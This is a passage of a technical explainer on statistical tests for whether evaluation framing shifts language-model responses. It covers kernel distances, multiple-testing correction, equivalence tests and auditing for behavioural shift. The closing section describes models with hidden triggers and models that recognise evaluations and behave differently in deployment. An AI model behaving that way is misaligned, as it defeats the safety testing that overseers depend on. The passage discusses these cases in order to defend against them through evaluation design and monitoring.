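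Dorigo also shows that if only a fraction ε of the responses change, the witness scores shrink in proportion to ε, while the squared MMD shrinks in proportion to ε². But chance errors in the scores shrink only like 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so the number needed to see the pattern still grows like 1/ε².

*Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) notes that the witness function does not estimate the difference between the two probability densities, so a witness-function score twice as high does not mean a difference in frequency twice as large. *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power* (2016) finds the witness function hard to interpret for some fine-grained differences. The paper's method instead picks a few points that best distinguish the samples, after allowing for chance variation.

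Even if the frame has no effect, some responses will score highest on the witness function, and a reader may see a pattern in them. Kübler and colleagues avoid this problem by learning the witness function from one part of the data and comparing the two groups' mean scores on the rest. In their experiments, this test was about as powerful as the MMD test or more powerful.

### Finding the tasks that differ

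When the statistic is a sum of per-task energy distances, the evaluator can see how much each task contributes. To claim that particular tasks differ, the evaluator needs a p-value for each one and a correction for testing many tasks. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the first k tasks as different. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the reported differences are false.

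Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The thresholds for these five are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the evaluator reports a difference on four tasks. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false report to 5%, the evaluator would report only the two tasks with p-values of at most 0.0025.

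If only one of 200 tasks differed, 999 shuffles would be too few for its p-value to reach the threshold of 0.00025.

The summed test can also reject when no single-task test does, because small shifts on many tasks add up. In that case, the evaluator can conclude that the frame affects responses to at least one task but can't tell which tasks are affected. The largest estimated distances are usually partly due to chance, so it is worth drawing new responses to those tasks before reporting the size of the effect.

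### Naming the behaviour and testing it again

A language model can help with the reading. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a model with a modified version of it. They group related prompts and split each group in two. One language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from the first half and proposes a sentence describing how the two versions differ. Another then scores responses from the second half by how well they fit the description, without being told which version produced them. They accept the descriptions that pass a rank test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

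One check of the method compared a Gemini model with a version instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, using prompts about other personas. In every run, at least one description of the difference that passed a test on new data named the right persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description. But descriptions that missed the persona also separated the two versions well, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it. Most of the descriptions that missed it gave related but vaguer traits. A description can therefore pass a test on new data and still capture only a side effect of the real change.

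*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses a similar method. A language model lists the differences between the responses in each pair, and the method clusters these differences into statements of the form "Model A does X more". The paper uses 500 held-out prompts for evaluation.

An evaluator can apply either method to two frames instead of two models, as long as the scoring model is given the task without the frame. The evaluator can then measure how often a named behaviour, such as "omits the warning about liver damage", occurs in each frame, report which frame has the higher rate, and judge how much harm the change could do.

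### Why finding nothing does not show equality

If p is 0.4, the frame may have no effect, or the test may have too little power to detect one. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, instead test the null hypothesis that the distributions differ by at least a stated limit. Rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller than that limit.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
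|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | The distance is zero | There is some difference |
| Tolerance test | The distance is at most the limit | The difference is larger than the limit |
| Equivalence test | The distance is at least the limit | The difference is smaller than the limit |

Failing to reject supports neither side in any of the three.

Liu and Gandy start from the triangle inequality. Let P̂ and Q̂ be the samples from P and Q. Then

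MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(P̂, P) + MMD(Q̂, Q)

The last two terms are sampling errors. The evaluator cannot observe them but can estimate how large they tend to be by bootstrapping, here by repeatedly reweighting the observed responses at random. The evaluator then adds the estimated 95th percentile of the errors' sum to the observed MMD and declares the distributions close if the total is below the limit.

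They also study a version based on a normal approximation, which has more power but gave too many findings of closeness in their simulations when the limit was small. They list energy distance as a future extension, but the distance kernel already meets their conditions for embeddings of length 1, so an evaluator can convert the limit with D = 2MMD².

The test needs a lot of data. In the painkiller example, suppose that responses are 0.6 apart on average and vary equally in 100 directions, and that the energy distance between ordinary answers and answers without the warning is 0.1. If the two frames are identical, 50 responses per frame can typically show only that D is below about 0.15, which does not rule out that every answer in one frame has lost its warning. With 1,000 responses per frame, the bound falls to about 0.008, which is still consistent with 28% of the answers having lost it.

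Ruling out a 10% change takes about 8,000 responses per frame, whereas detecting one with the ordinary test takes about 490. Counting is also far more efficient for ruling out a change. If a perfect detector finds a warning in 70% of 1,000 answers in each frame, the evaluator can rule out a change of more than about 3.4 percentage points.

Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the limit so that the test would pass with a given probability, such as 80%, if the distributions were equal. With 50 painkiller responses per frame, that limit would be an energy distance of about 0.22, more than twice the distance caused by removing every warning. This method bases the limit on what the sample can establish, which may have little to do with how large a difference is acceptable.

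To claim that the frames are close on all 20 tasks, the evaluator has to run the equivalence test on each task, and all 20 must pass. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the claim can be wrong only if a task where the frames are not close also passes.

### Behavioural shift auditing

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a tolerance test for checking whether a model has changed. Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, and a scoring function gives each response a number from 0 to 1, such as its toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, tries to tell the two sets of scores apart. For scores b and b′ on a new prompt, the accumulated evidence is multiplied by

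[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(τ)

where τ is the tolerance. The distance between the versions is the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the permitted kind can achieve. If this distance is at most τ, the factor averages at most (1 + τ)/exp(τ), which is never above 1. The product therefore works like the e-values described earlier, and the auditor can stop and report a change as soon as it reaches 20.

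The experiments with τ = 0 covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters after further training had removed their safety behaviour. Each test used up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. In comparisons of each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

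They then used ordinary variation to set the tolerance, τ. For toxicity, τ was 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. Five versions of Llama 3 trained on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and translation, exceeded it in every repeat. For translation quality, τ was 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in its prompt. Aya 23 8B, a much better translator, exceeded that in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

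An evaluator could use the same test on two frames and set the tolerance τ to the distance between two wordings of the deployment frame. However, a test that raised no alarm would not show that the frames are close, because closeness is the null hypothesis. The tolerance is also hard to set. In a case study on toxicity, Richter and colleagues found that the estimated distances for the more altered models kept rising as they added data, up to the whole dataset, so τ depends partly on how much data the evaluator uses to estimate it.

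### Tying a tolerance to harm

Ideally, the limit would come from the amount of harm that an evaluator is willing to accept. Let h(x) be the harm done by response x, on a scale from 0 to 1. If h belongs to the class of scores that the kernel defines, then

|E h(X) − E h(Y)| ≤ ‖h‖ √(D/2)

where ‖h‖ is larger the more sharply harm changes between nearby embeddings. A small enough energy distance therefore guarantees a small difference in average harm.

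Harm can differ sharply between responses with similar embeddings. Frias found a cosine similarity of 0.96 between opposite instructions about a study drug, which corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.28. If one instruction is harmless and the other has a harm of 1, ‖h‖ must be at least 1.9. To guarantee that average harm differs by less than one percentage point, D would then have to be below about 0.00006. Showing that D is this small would take about 140,000 responses per frame under the painkiller assumptions. Other pairs of sentences could make ‖h‖ even larger.

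A single tolerance also means that fewer answers can change when the change is more conspicuous. If answers that lose their warning are at an energy distance of 0.1 from ordinary ones, up to 10% of answers can lose it within a tolerance of 0.001. If answers that switch to bullet points are at an energy distance of 0.4, only 5% can switch within the same tolerance.

Limits on the rates of known harms are easier to justify. A tolerance based on paraphrases is useful for testing whether the frame changes responses more than ordinary rewording does, but it is not a safety threshold.

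### Prompts outside the sample

The results of all these tests apply only to the prompts the evaluator used. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one unless the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger need not involve deception. For example, a self-driving car that handles snow badly may be tested in hardly any snow.

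The earlier calculation for rare behaviours also applies to prompts. If a trigger appears in 1% of prompts, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen tasks contains it, and drawing more responses to the same tasks does not lower that chance.

A better statistical method cannot make up for prompts missing from the evaluation. Suppose the trigger may appear in 10% of deployment prompts but never appears in the evaluation prompts, and the model always causes harm when the trigger appears. Srivastava's lower bound implies that, in the worst case, any estimate of the deployment harm rate based on the evaluation alone has an average error of at least 2.5 percentage points.

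A similar problem arises if a model classifies every prompt from the evaluator as a test, including those worded as deployment prompts. The energy distance between its responses to the two kinds of prompt is then zero, no matter how differently it behaves with real users. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that when a model can infer that it is being evaluated, its behaviour under test cannot by itself rule out different behaviour in deployment.

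Real traffic and varied prompts help with both problems. Replaying a real request exactly removes the difference between test and deployment, although copies of long agent tasks are rarely exact. Varying the cues and tasks makes the model less likely to treat all the prompts alike.

Testing a random sample of traffic puts an upper limit on how common a trigger is likely to be. If none of 3,000 randomly sampled requests sets off a harmful behaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such requests would. But at a million requests a day, the behaviour could still occur almost 1,000 times daily, and the limit does not cover kinds of request that users have not yet made. Srivastava therefore includes monitoring after deployment among the safeguards needed when testing cannot settle the question.
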